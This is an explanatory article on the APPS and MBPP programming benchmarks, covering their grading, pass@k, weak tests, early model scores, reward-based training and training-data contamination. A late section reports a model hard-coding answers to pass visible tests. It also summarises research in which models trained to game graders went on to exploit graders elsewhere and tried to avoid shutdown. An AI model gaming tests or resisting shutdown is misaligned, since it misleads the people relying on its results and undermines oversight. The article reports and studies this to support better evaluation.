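# APPS and MBPP: two 2021 datasets for testing whether language models can write programs

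## What the two datasets contain and how programs are graded

APPS and MBPP are two collections of programming problems for measuring how well language models write programs. A language model learns to continue text, and because programs are text, it can attempt to write them too. A group based mostly at the University of California, Berkeley released APPS, short for Automated Programming Progress Standard, in May 2021. It contains 10,000 problems from programming websites. Google released MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, that August, with 974 much shorter tasks. Both are benchmarks, or fixed sets of problems for comparing models, and both reserve some problems for training.

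Both datasets use much the same procedure. A model reads a problem in English and writes a Python program, and a grading script runs that program on test cases, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program must produce.

### Why graders run the code

Researchers used to score generated code mostly by comparing it with a human's answer. A common measure was BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference text. This overlap is a poor measure of whether a program is correct, because renaming every variable removes much of it without breaking the program. Changing one "less than" sign to "less than or equal" can also break a program while barely reducing the overlap.

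Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, showed that a model's BLEU score can rise on harder problems even as it solves fewer of them. They compared each generated program with every human solution to the same problem and kept the highest BLEU score. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 27.1 on the easiest problems, 29.1 on the middle band and 29.3 on the hardest, while the share of problems it solved fell from 3.9% to 0.57% to zero. On the two harder bands, it also had a lower BLEU score than a version of GPT-2 with less than a twentieth as many parameters, although GPT-Neo solved more problems overall.

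Two other papers from that summer also found that BLEU is a poor measure of whether a program is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs for four tasks and found that the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, which introduced MBPP, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) found little correlation between BLEU and success.

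Ideally, a grader would prove that a program is correct for every possible input. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, note that such proofs are hard even in narrow domains and that a general tool for arbitrary problems is even further off. Benchmarks therefore use a finite list of test cases, so the reliability of a grade depends on the quality of those tests.

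### APPS

APPS contains problem statements, human solutions and test cases scraped from seven coding sites, including Codeforces, Codewars, AtCoder and Kattis, where programmers practise and compete. Graduate and undergraduate students on the research team spent six months cleaning the material. They repaired the formatting of equations and removed problems that depended on a picture, as well as near-duplicates, which they found by comparing the vocabulary of the statements. The finished dataset has 131,777 test cases and 232,421 reference solutions, which are programs supplied as correct answers.

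The statements average 293 words, and many present the task through a story. In one, Mahmoud and Ehab take turns subtracting from a number, and the program must determine who wins. Mahmoud can subtract only even amounts, and Ehab can subtract only odd ones. The program only needs to check whether the starting number is even.

Half of the APPS problems are for training and half for testing. Each website rates difficulty on its own scale, so APPS converts the ratings to three levels. The cut-offs for Kattis are ratings of 3 and 5.

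| Level | Training | Test | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 2,639 | 1,000 | Counting the vowels in a string |
| Interview | 2,000 | 3,000 | Trees, graphs and other data structures |
| Competition | 361 | 1,000 | The top school and college contests |

The test half is therefore much harder than the training half. It also has most of the test cases, which was one purpose of the split. Test problems average 21.2 test cases each, which leaves about five per training problem.

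Problems come in two formats. In the call-based format, the model usually receives the first line of a function and must complete the function so that it returns the answer. In the standard-input format, the model must write a whole program that reads its input as text and prints the result. Most of the test problems use the standard-input format, according to Chen and colleagues.

### MBPP

Austin and colleagues suspected that models did badly on contest problems partly because the problem statements obscure the algorithm needed, so they wanted literal descriptions for MBPP. Google's crowdworkers, who had a basic knowledge of Python and could consult the internet, each wrote a short problem statement, a self-contained function that solves it, and three test cases. The statement is usually a single sentence, and the median solution has five lines. Austin and colleagues tagged 100 random tasks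 and found that 58 involved mathematics and 43 involved processing lists, with some tasks in both groups.

MBPP's test cases are assert statements, lines of Python that raise an error if a condition is false. Task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string, and one of its tests is `assert remove_Occ("hello","l") == "heo"`. The standard prompt includes all three asserts along with the one-sentence task description. The asserts specify the function's name and the form of its arguments, which the description often doesn't, but including them also means that the model sees every test before it writes the program. An APPS problem statement normally includes a few examples, and the grader also uses tests that the statement doesn't show.

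The models of 2021 made little use of the extra information. With three asserts in the prompt, the model solved only three more problems than with one. Occasionally, though, a program hard-coded the visible answers.

Ten of the MBPP tasks serve as worked examples for few-shot prompting, in which the prompt shows a model a few solved problems without changing its weights. Another 500 tasks form the test set, 374 are for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on examples of the task), and the remaining 90 are for validation (checking choices during development).

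Crowdsourcing left defects in some MBPP tasks. Some functions unnecessarily took a list and its length as separate arguments. One task's only instruction was to "count the number of squares in a rectangle". Some reference solutions silently truncated a decimal number to an integer, and the tests expected the truncated result. MBPP's creators reviewed part of the collection by hand, rewrote some tasks and discarded others, which left an edited version of 426 tasks. Later work uses 427 and often calls this version "sanitized". On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, the largest model's success rate rose from 63% to 79% after editing, which had changed the wording or tests of 71 of them. Scores on edited MBPP and the full set are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

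### From test results to a score

The test-case average is the fraction of test cases a program passes on each problem, averaged over all problems. Strict accuracy is the fraction of problems on which the program passes every test case. A program that passes 20 of 21 test cases on a problem scores about 0.95 on that problem under the test-case average and 0 under strict accuracy.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported both strict accuracy and a lenient measure that gives partial credit, because models at the time solved so few problems that strict accuracy alone could hide real improvement. They expected later researchers to drop the lenient measure, and Chen and colleagues did so within months. A program can easily earn partial credit without doing anything to solve the problem. If every answer is YES or NO, a program that always prints YES may pass a large share of the tests.

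A model can write a different program each time a researcher samples from it, so a score also depends on the number of attempts. The measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test case. With a single attempt it is the same thing as strict accuracy. One could estimate it by drawing exactly k programs per problem and looking for a success, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

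pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all possible handfuls of k programs. The numerator counts the handfuls made up entirely of wrong ones, so the fraction is the chance of total failure. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

If 2 of 80 samples for a problem are correct, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 78/80, or 2.5%. For k = 10, the fraction reduces to (70 × 69)/(80 × 79), about 0.764, so pass@10 is about 23.6%. For k = 80, every sample is drawn, including the two correct ones, so pass@80 is 100%. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.025)^10 gives 22.4% for pass@10, but Chen and colleagues show that this kind of estimate is biased.

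The MBPP results were close to this example. Austin and colleagues sampled 80 programs per task, and many of the tasks they counted as solved had only one or two correct programs among the 80. Their main measure was the share of tasks solved by at least one sample, which amounts to pass@80. They also reported the share of all samples that were correct, which amounts to pass@1. In one set-up, the same model scored 58.4% on the first measure and 16.8% on the second. The higher score is meaningful for a user who has tests to pick out a correct program, but a user without tests can expect results closer to the lower score.

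### A program that passes and is too slow

Hendrycks and colleagues print one APPS problem with a solution by GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) that earned full marks. The input is a string of up to 65,000 digits, each from 1 to 9. The program must count the substrings (unbroken stretches of the string) that form an even number. Identical substrings in different places count separately.

GPT-2's program converts every substring to an integer and checks whether it is even. The logic is correct, and the program passes all 18 test cases. But a string of length n has n(n+1)/2 substrings, or about 2.1 billion for n = 65,000, with an average length of more than 21,000 digits. Converting them all would take longer than the few seconds that contest sites typically allow.

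A competent contestant would notice that only the last digit decides whether a number is even. If the digit at position i is even, then all i substrings that end there are even, one for each starting point. A program can therefore go through the string once and add up the positions of the even digits. In 1234, the even digits are at positions 2 and 4, so the answer is 6 (the substrings 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234). At the stated limit, this takes 65,000 steps.

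So either the 18 test cases contain nothing near that limit, or the grader allowed far more time than a contest would. The first is quite likely. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's paper on its contest-programming system, reports that Codeforces does not display test cases in full when they exceed about 400 characters, so a scraper cannot collect the long inputs that expose slow programs.

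Some programs fail because they are too slow. Chen and colleagues ran APPS with a three-second limit and separately counted programs whose only failures were timeouts. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 3.7% of the interview-level problems within the limit, and 7.9% when those slow programs were included. An APPS score therefore depends partly on the time limit the evaluator sets.

### How far a pass can be trusted

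A program can pass every test case it is given and still be wrong. These false positives are more likely when a problem has few test cases. APPS averages 21.2 test cases per problem, but 890 problems in the test half have only two and 765 have three, together a third of that half.

Hendrycks and colleagues knew this and checked by hand every such problem that GPT-Neo had passed. They found that 8 of the 12 passes on two-test problems were false positives, as was 1 of the 6 passes on three-test problems. The paper reports a false-positive rate of under 1% because it divides the 8 by 886, the number of two-test problems that the model had not truly solved (890 minus 4). This correctly measures how often a failure is counted as a success. But readers of a benchmark score usually want to know how likely a pass is to be genuine, and on the two-test problems that likelihood was one in three. The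 two figures differ so much because GPT-Neo failed nearly every problem, which makes the denominator large. Its strict accuracy over the whole test set was 1.12%, or 56 problems. If the hand check covered the same run, at least 9 of those 56 passes were spurious.

The AlphaCode researchers found a similar problem when they looked beyond the problems with two or three tests. They drew 10,000 programs per problem from a model with one billion parameters, picked 50 of the APPS problems that it had solved, and read one passing program for each. Sixty percent were wrong, and 70% were either wrong or too slow. These figures come from a validation split and reflect heavy sampling from a weak model. Ten thousand attempts give wrong programs many chances to pass, and a model that usually writes correct code would produce fewer false positives on the same tests. Still, more tests clearly help. For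 their own dataset, CodeContests, the researchers altered existing inputs to make new ones, kept those on which 30 correct solutions gave the same output, and dropped validation and test problems that still had too little test coverage. The false-positive rate fell from 62% to 4%.

MBPP has only three test cases per task, but its tasks are simpler than those in APPS. These tests can miss wrong programs. Task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, but no test string contains that character more than twice, so a program that deletes every occurrence passes. Every solution that Austin and colleagues sampled from their best model did this. To measure how common the problem was, they wrote deliberately difficult tests for 50 of the 500 test tasks. The model had solved 33 of the 50 under the normal tests and solved 29 under the harder ones,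 a loss of about 12%. This estimate is based on a difference of only four tasks, and it probably understates the number of bad programs, since a task still counted as solved if any one of its many samples passed.

Liu and colleagues automated this kind of probing with a tool called EvalPlus. It prompts ChatGPT with a reference solution and some existing inputs to generate more demanding ones. It then creates many variants of these through small changes suited to the data type, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discards any input the task does not allow. Finally, it runs the candidate program and the reference solution on the inputs and compares their outputs. On HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 hand-written Python problems, EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per problem from under 10 to 764. Pass@k dropped by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k,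 and some models changed places in the ranking. An early version of MBPP+, the equivalent for MBPP, had 399 tasks, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, a mirror of the project's release notes.

This method assumes the reference solution is correct, but MBPP's references and tests contain errors that make correct programs fail. In April 2024 the maintainers of EvalPlus cut MBPP+ to 378 tasks because some of the original MBPP tests were wrong. They said users could expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 percentage points with this cut and better reference outputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports another 28 tasks on which every program that passed the original tests, from every model, failed the extended ones. The paper excludes these tasks on the suspicion that the bugs are in the extended tests rather than in all of the programs.

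Faulty items matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the failures that are left. Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *MHPP*, went through the errors that GPT-4 and other strong models made on MBPP and blamed 18.82% of them on the dataset. Bad tests were only part of it. Unclear descriptions accounted for 10.59% of the errors, and missing constraints or incorrect test cases for 8.23%. (The percentages would fit 16, 9 and 7 out of 85 errors, so the sample was probably small.)

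The edited version of MBPP still contains errors. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had a model write alternative solutions to all 427 edited tasks and ran those solutions against the tests. They found a bug in either the reference function or the test cases of six tasks (229, 438, 461, 579, 769 and 802), although Google's researchers had checked the tasks by hand nearly five years earlier.

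## What models could solve in 2021 and 2022

Faulty tests limit how high a model can score, but no model in 2021 came near that limit. The early results are outdated, but they show where models failed and how much scores depended on the number of attempts and the wording of the prompt.

### The first APPS scores

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four models on APPS: GPT-Neo, two sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights were not public. They first trained the GPT-2 models on 30 GB of Python from GitHub, then fine-tuned them and GPT-Neo on the training half of APPS. For GPT-3, they used few-shot prompting with two solved problems.

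GPT-Neo did best, but solved only 1.12% of the APPS test set and 3.90% of the introductory problems. GPT-3 solved 3 of the 5,000 test problems. The smallest GPT-2 solved about 20, though it has less than a thousandth as many parameters. Two of the three problems GPT-3 solved were simple exercises, such as implementing a given formula, and the researchers thought it might have memorised or guessed the answer to the third.

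About 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems had syntax errors, which prevent Python from running a program, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. Syntax errors do not fully explain why GPT-3 wrote fewer correct programs, though. Of its roughly 410 introductory programs without syntax errors, 2 were correct, compared with 39 of about 970 for GPT-Neo.

The researchers' use of beam search may also have lowered the APPS scores. Beam search extends several of the most probable partial programs at once and keeps the best. Austin and colleagues later found that it did worse on MBPP than random sampling at any setting they tried, because it often repeated lines of code endlessly. They used a different model, so the size of any such effect on APPS is unknown.

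### A thousand attempts with Codex

Codex was a 12-billion-parameter GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on 159 GB of Python from GitHub. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune it on APPS, but they included one example from the problem statement in each prompt to show the expected format. With one attempt per problem, Codex did about as well as GPT-Neo on introductory problems and worse on interview problems, but it did far better with many attempts.

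| Codex-12B on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| pass@100 | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| pass@1000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |
| pass@1 after filtering 1,000 programs | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |

The extra attempts helped Codex on a small group of competition problems and did nothing for most. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of success per attempt, 1,000 attempts would solve about 18% of them, but Codex solved only 3.23%.

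A user still has to find a correct program among the 1,000. Filtering does this with the examples in the problem statement, usually three of them:

1. Sample 1,000 programs from the model.
2. Run each program on the examples and discard those that fail.
3. Submit one of the remaining programs to the full set of tests.

Human contestants can check their programs against the same examples, so filtering gives the model no hidden information. On introductory problems, filtering achieved more than 90% of the pass@1000 score with a single submission. The model still has to write 1,000 programs for each problem, which the label "pass@1" does not show.

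The competition scores look suspiciously high compared with the interview scores. Codex solved nearly as large a share of the harder competition problems, and almost all of its successes remained after filtering. Having too few tests is a likely reason, since many of the problems with only two test cases are competition problems.

Time limits, in contrast, lower the scores. If programs that fail only by timing out are counted as correct, pass@1000 more than doubles on interview problems and rises from 3.23% to 5.85% on competition problems, but only from 25.02% to 27.77% on introductory problems. Larger relative gains on harder problems are to be expected, because a hard contest problem often has an obvious slow solution and the difficulty lies in finding a fast one.

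### MBPP scores and model size

Austin and colleagues tested general language models with between 244 million and 137 billion parameters on MBPP. The models were trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Less than 1% of the training data came from web pages that mixed code and text, and the researchers had not specifically included source code files.

The paper's headline result is that the largest model could solve 59.6% of the tasks without fine-tuning, where a task counts as solved if any of 80 samples is correct. Only about 17% of individual samples were correct.

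Each doubling of a model's parameters added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks solved by at least one of the 80 samples, and this trend showed no sign of flattening at the largest size. The share of individual samples that were correct also grew, but less regularly. On 100 of the original tasks, it rose from 4% to 8% between 8 and 68 billion parameters, then to 21% at 137 billion.

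Fine-tuning on 374 tasks for only 100 steps raised the share of problems a model solved in at least one of 80 attempts by about 10 percentage points at most model sizes. With so little data, the models probably learned more about the expected form of an answer than about programming.

The score also depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt. The headline score came from the best set, and the model solved far fewer tasks with many of the others. Some bad sets led it to write long, repetitive programs, and failed programs often borrowed a data structure from one of the examples. The model also solved different tasks with different sets. Counting a task as solved if the model solved it with any of the prompts raised the score to 66.4%, although part of that gain came from having more attempts.

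Rewriting unclear tasks had a larger effect than fine-tuning. On the 100 tasks that appear in both versions of MBPP, the largest model solved 16 more after the rewriting and still solved every task it had solved before. About two of those 16 had not been edited, so random variation accounts for a small part of the rise. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35% to 45%. Many of the useful edits added a missing detail, such as the need to flatten a nested list before summing it.

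### Hints from people

Missing details might cause failures, so Austin and colleagues tested whether a person could supply them in conversation, using 50 tasks from edited MBPP. The model wrote a program, and a participant replied with a one-sentence hint or correction, up to four times. Hints could mention names from the code but not include large pieces of code.

The model solved 30% of the tasks without help, 55% after one hint and over 65% after four. One hint helped more than giving the model five attempts on its own. Without help, it could not solve ten of the tasks at all. The description of one of these was to find the most common words in a dictionary, but to pass the tests a program had to return only the top four, in descending order. The participant worked this out from the tests and told the model.

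That example also shows that some of the gain came from the participants' own reasoning, since they could read the tests and find the bug. The model rarely responded well to a request to restore an earlier version, and this got worse as the conversation grew longer.

### Predicting what a program outputs

Austin and colleagues also tested whether the 137-billion-parameter model could work out what a program does by asking it to predict the output of an MBPP reference solution for a given input. The prompt contained some combination of the program, the task description and two other test cases.

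The model predicted 16.4% of outputs correctly when given only the program, and 27.2% when given two test cases but no program. Giving it both raised the score only to 28.8%, even though the program fully determines the output. Fine-tuning on this kind of question raised the program-only score to 20.8% but did not help when the prompt included test cases. The researchers concluded that the model was not really reading the code, and that what it did fell far short of what people would call understanding.

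The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the model had to state the output immediately, without writing down any intermediate values. A person who had to trace a loop this way would also make mistakes. A few months later, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, tested whether this restriction explained the model's errors. In *Show Your Work*, they used the same family of models and trained the 137-billion-parameter one to write a trace on a "scratchpad", listing each line of the program as it ran and the value of every variable after it.

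The scratchpad helped, but only with enough training data. Trained only on the MBPP training tasks, the model predicted all three outputs correctly for 5.1% of tasks when it used a scratchpad and 10.3% when it answered directly. The researchers then added about 17,000 programs that the model had written itself. The scratchpad score rose to 17.3%, while the direct score fell to 5.1%. Adding further traces and single-line examples from other sources raised the scratchpad score to 26.6%. These results cover only the 212 test tasks with traces short enough for the model to write out.

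The model had some of this ability before this training. On small artificial programs, with only three worked traces in the prompt, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 11% to 26.5%. The researchers relaxed the scoring slightly because the model kept using the wrong name for the final variable. The direct test therefore underestimated what the model could do, although most of its predictions were still wrong with a scratchpad.

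Better tracing did not make the model better at writing programs either. After the full course of trace training, it solved 54% of MBPP tasks, compared with 62% before. Predicting outputs and writing code were partly separate skills in these models, so failure to predict outputs is a poor basis for judging how they wrote code. Later models traced programs far more reliably. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) reports 77% to 81% accuracy on MBPP functions with nested loops for models trained on compact traces.

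### Did the wording of contest problems hide the algorithm?

Models did much better on MBPP than on APPS. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested a later Codex model on both datasets after removing the worked examples from the problem statements. The model's pass@1 was 58.1% on the edited version of MBPP, but 27.2%, 5.1% and 1.8% on the three levels of APPS. The MBPP paper had suggested that the wording of contest problems might partly explain such a gap.

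The most direct test of this came from Kuznia, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*. Crowdworkers rewrote 373 APPS problems in two stages. They first removed repetition and replaced invented situations with plain instructions, then cut the text to the minimum an expert would need. Codex's average strict accuracy rose from 30.5% on the original statements to 34.8% on the first version and 35.6% on the second. (The starting score is far above the earlier Codex results, but the researchers used a different Codex model and a selection of problems.)

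Using summaries instead of the original problem statements raised accuracy by about 7 points on introductory problems and by 4 to 7 points on interview problems. At competition level, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 5.7%, which is one extra problem out of 105. The paper's headline average gain of about 8 points counts the better of the two summaries for each problem, chosen after grading, so the summaries get two chances and the original statement gets only one.

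DeepMind's researchers found much larger effects when they simplified five problems for a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode. One problem describes a girl who repeatedly combines parts of a number sequence and wants to make its largest value as small as possible. The simplified version asks for the bitwise AND of all the numbers, an operation that keeps only the binary digits they have in common. The share of correct programs rose from 12% to 56%. But the main difficulty is realising that the answer is the AND of all the numbers, which the new wording states outright. In another test in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, a wordier description of an already simplified problem slightly raised the success rate, from 17.1% to 19.4%, so length alone was not the obstacle there.

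Models also struggled with tasks that had several steps, even when each step was plainly worded. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks by chaining simple instructions, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added instruction cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. On MBPP, models also had trouble with tasks that combined several requirements, and sometimes solved a more familiar problem with similar keywords instead. For example, when asked for the largest number that could be formed from a list of digits, the model wrote code that returned the largest digit.

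*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer, much stronger models on 83 contest problems, with and without an expert's explanation of the algorithm. The explanation raised average pass@1 from 23.2% to 37.7%. On the hardest third of the problems, the score rose only from 8.0% to 16.5%. Many models therefore could not turn a correct plan into a working program. Misreading was rare. An expert checked 22 explanations written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and found only one that misstated or omitted a crucial detail of the problem.

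*StoryCoder* (2026) describes a method that rewrites coding problems as narratives, which produced better results than the original statements. These narratives state the constraints and the goal explicitly, whereas a contest story may leave the solver to extract them. How the information is arranged may therefore matter more than whether there is a story.

The conjecture is partly right. The 2022 Codex model lost some points on the easier APPS problems because of their wording, but too few to explain the gap with MBPP. Wording made almost no difference at competition level, where the models failed mostly because they lacked the algorithm or could not implement it.

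### Choosing among many programs

AlphaCode extended the approach of sampling many programs and filtering them. APPS lacked some information the full system needed, so DeepMind fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the APPS training problems and used a simpler version of the method. The table compares this model with Codex when each could submit five programs per problem after filtering.

| Model | Programs sampled | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
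|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 1,000 | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion parameters | 1,000 | 14.36% | 5.63% | 4.58% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion parameters | 10,000 | 18.18% | 8.21% | 6.65% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion parameters | 50,000 | 20.36% | 9.66% | 7.75% |

AlphaCode, with a twelfth of Codex's parameters, did better on the two harder levels, but it had trained on APPS problems and Codex had not. Sampling 50 times as many programs added 6 points at the introductory level and 3 at the competition level. Some of these successes are false positives, which become more likely as more programs are sampled.

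Filtering needs examples to check against, and a user may not have any. Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft introduced CodeT, which has the model write its own tests. The model first writes a set of programs. It then writes test cases for the same problem, in response to a second prompt that ends with the start of an assert statement. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass, and CodeT submits a program from the highest-scoring group.

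Multiplying the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass guards against bad tests. In one HumanEval problem, a program had to check whether all numbers in a list were below a threshold. A group of 30 programs handled the boundary incorrectly but passed 226 of the tests the model wrote, while the correct group of 61 programs passed only 218. The correct group still scored higher, 13,298 to 6,780.

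With 50 generated programs per APPS problem, CodeT raised pass@1 from 27.2% to 34.6% on introductory problems, from 5.1% to 8.1% on interview problems, and from 1.8% to 2.2% on competition problems. On edited MBPP, with 100 programs per task, it raised pass@1 from 58.1% to 67.7%.

At least one of the 50 samples passed the official tests on 12.1% of competition-level problems, but CodeT usually failed to pick a passing one, which partly explains its small gain at that level. The method relies on wrong programs behaving differently from one another, but on hard problems the model often wrote trivial programs, which can easily behave alike. The model's tests can also contain the same mistakes as its programs. One HumanEval problem ambiguously asked for the sum of the first and last values in a list, and the programs in CodeT's top-ranked group added up the whole list.

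## Training on the problems, deliberately and by accident

Filtering and CodeT use tests to choose among finished programs without changing the model. Developers can also use test results to train the model. They have also accidentally trained models on the test problems themselves, because copies and close variants of them are common online.

### Turning tests into a reward

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model human solutions and makes their text more probable. It does not check whether the model's own programs work. Reinforcement learning does, by training the model on the results of its own attempts:

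1. Sample programs from the model for a problem.
2. Run each program on the test cases.
3. Convert the result into a number, the reward.
4. Adjust the model so that programs with high rewards become more probable and programs with low rewards less probable.

The size of each adjustment depends on r − b, where r is the program's reward and b is a baseline, the reward the model would normally get. A program whose reward is above the baseline becomes more probable.

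An early example is *CodeRL* (2022), in which Le, Wang and colleagues at Salesforce trained a 770-million-parameter model on APPS. A program earned +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing one, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. Models of the time solved so few APPS problems that a pass-or-fail reward would have been the same for nearly every sample. Each sampled program's advantage was its reward minus the reward of a baseline program, which the model wrote by always choosing the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). If the baseline program ran but failed a test, a sampled program that passed every test had an advantage of 1 − (−0.3) = 1.3, and one that did not compile had an advantage of −0.7.

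A single reward for a whole program does not show which line was wrong. The researchers therefore trained a second model, called a critic, to predict the test result from the program's text, and used its estimates to weight individual tokens. The full system did better than fine-tuning alone but still solved under 3% of APPS problems with one attempt.

Researchers still use both datasets for training. *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation* (Kuang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of improving training data on APPS, MBPP and CodeContests, using four models from the Qwen and Llama families. The methods were rewriting programs to add variety, removing faulty examples, selecting the best examples, tidying the code, and having a stronger model write new examples. The researchers left out 663 of the 5,000 APPS training problems because these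 had no test cases for checking the altered code.

New examples from a stronger model helped most, raising pass@1 by 61% on APPS, 74% on CodeContests and 12% on MBPP (apparently relative to the earlier score, not in percentage points). No combination of two methods consistently did better than this one alone. The new data also made the models' programs somewhat harder to maintain, which tests alone would not detect.

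### When the tests become the target

One of the hard-coded answers in the 2021 MBPP experiments was for a task that asks for a function to recognise Woodall numbers, which have the form n × 2ⁿ − 1. The only positive example among the task's three tests is 383, which is 6 × 2⁶ − 1. Austin and colleagues found that their model wrote a function that returned True for 383 and False for everything else. The function passed all three tests, but it would wrongly reject every other Woodall number, such as 7 or 23.

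That model could copy the answer because the prompt contained the tests, and nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Reinforcement learning on the same three tests would give its program full marks and make the model more likely to write similar programs. Hiding the tests makes this kind of copying harder, and using more tests makes it less likely to succeed.

Learning to exploit a grader can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on over a thousand examples of gaming the evaluation in harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then exploited graders in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also gave some harmful answers on unrelated topics and tried to avoid being shut down.

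*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep models from learning to special-case tests. The researchers fine-tuned models on MBPP solutions that worked only for the given tests, but changed the training prompts to ask for such solutions. When later given ordinary prompts, these models special-cased the tests less often than models trained without the added request. A likely reason is that the models could produce the bad solutions by following the request, so training changed their default behaviour less.

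### Searching for MBPP in training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test problems or their solutions, either copied or reworded. A model that has seen an answer may recall it, so its score can overstate how well it would do on new problems. In 2021, Austin and colleagues found that only 32 of the 974 MBPP problems had more than half of their lines in the pre-training data. Later estimates range from almost none of the problems to all of them, mainly because researchers searched for different things.

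Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced The Stack, a large collection of source code from GitHub for training models. They searched its Python files for the exact wording of each benchmark task. At most one file contained an MBPP task description, while about 300 contained one from HumanEval. When they removed these files and retrained a small model, its pass@100 on MBPP fell from 61.0% to 58.3%. Since at most one of the removed files contained MBPP text, chance may explain much of the drop.

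Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, also searched The Stack's Python files, but for programs resembling the reference solutions. They found a match for 104 of the 500 MBPP test problems, even though a filter had already removed exact copies of benchmark text. They compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length and counted the character edits needed to turn one into the other. They then ran the 500 closest stretches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs that compares structure and ignores variable names. A perfect score on either measure counted as a match.

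This method finds copies with renamed variables, but it also produces false matches. One MBPP solution counts the numbers in a list that are at least zero. Dolos scored it as a perfect match for a program that counts those that are at most zero, because the two have the same structure. MBPP solutions are so short that some coincidences like this are inevitable.

Dai and colleagues arrived at the 65.4% contamination rate for the MBPP test set by searching Bing for each task description and flagging any whose similarity to a page exceeded 0.7. They also noticed many of the tasks on tutorial sites such as GeeksforGeeks, which the crowdworkers were free to consult. A web match shows that a developer could have collected the problem, not that a particular model trained on it. Some matches may also be later copies of MBPP itself.

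Spiesberger and colleagues searched for the same task in any wording and found at least one match for every problem.

| Study | What counted as a match | Where | MBPP problems matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues | More than half of the lines | Google's pre-training data | 3.3% |
| Kocetkov and colleagues | Exact task description | The Stack | One file at most |
| Riddell and colleagues | Near-identical text or structure of the solution | The Stack | 20.8% |
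| Riddell and colleagues | Near-identical text or structure of the solution | The Pile, an older text and code collection | 3.6% |
| Dai and colleagues | Similar task description | The web | 65.4% |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Same task, or one that includes it | Training data of Olmo 3 | 100% |

### Are leaked problems easier?

StarCoderBase, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, trained on The Stack. It solved 41.6% of the MBPP test problems overall, but 71.2% of the 104 with a match in that data and 33.8% of the rest. Its score falls to 29.7% when problems with looser matches are also excluded.

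This drop alone does not show that the model benefited from the leak, because simple programs are both more likely to appear in GitHub code and easier to write. If the 104 problems were easier than the rest, any model's score would fall without them.

Riddell and colleagues tested this with CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, which had matches for the solutions to only 2 of the 104 problems. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104 and 19.6% of the whole test set, which works out to about 22% of the other 396. The leaked problems were therefore harder than average for a model that had seen few of their solutions, which is good evidence that StarCoderBase's advantage on them came from its training data. But the two models were trained on different code, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how large the effect is.

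Seeing a solution in training doesn't guarantee that a model will solve the problem either. StarCoderBase failed some problems even though close matches to their solutions appeared at least ten times in its training data. One problem was to find the closest number smaller than n, which only requires returning n − 1. That line appears in many programs, but usually with nothing that connects it to this problem.

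### Reworded duplicates

A training example can reveal how to solve a test problem even if the two share no text. Spiesberger and colleagues call such an example a semantic duplicate if it states the same task, states a broader task that includes it, or supplies the idea needed to solve it. For an MBPP task on flattening a nested list, they found a recursive function that does the same job with entirely different code.

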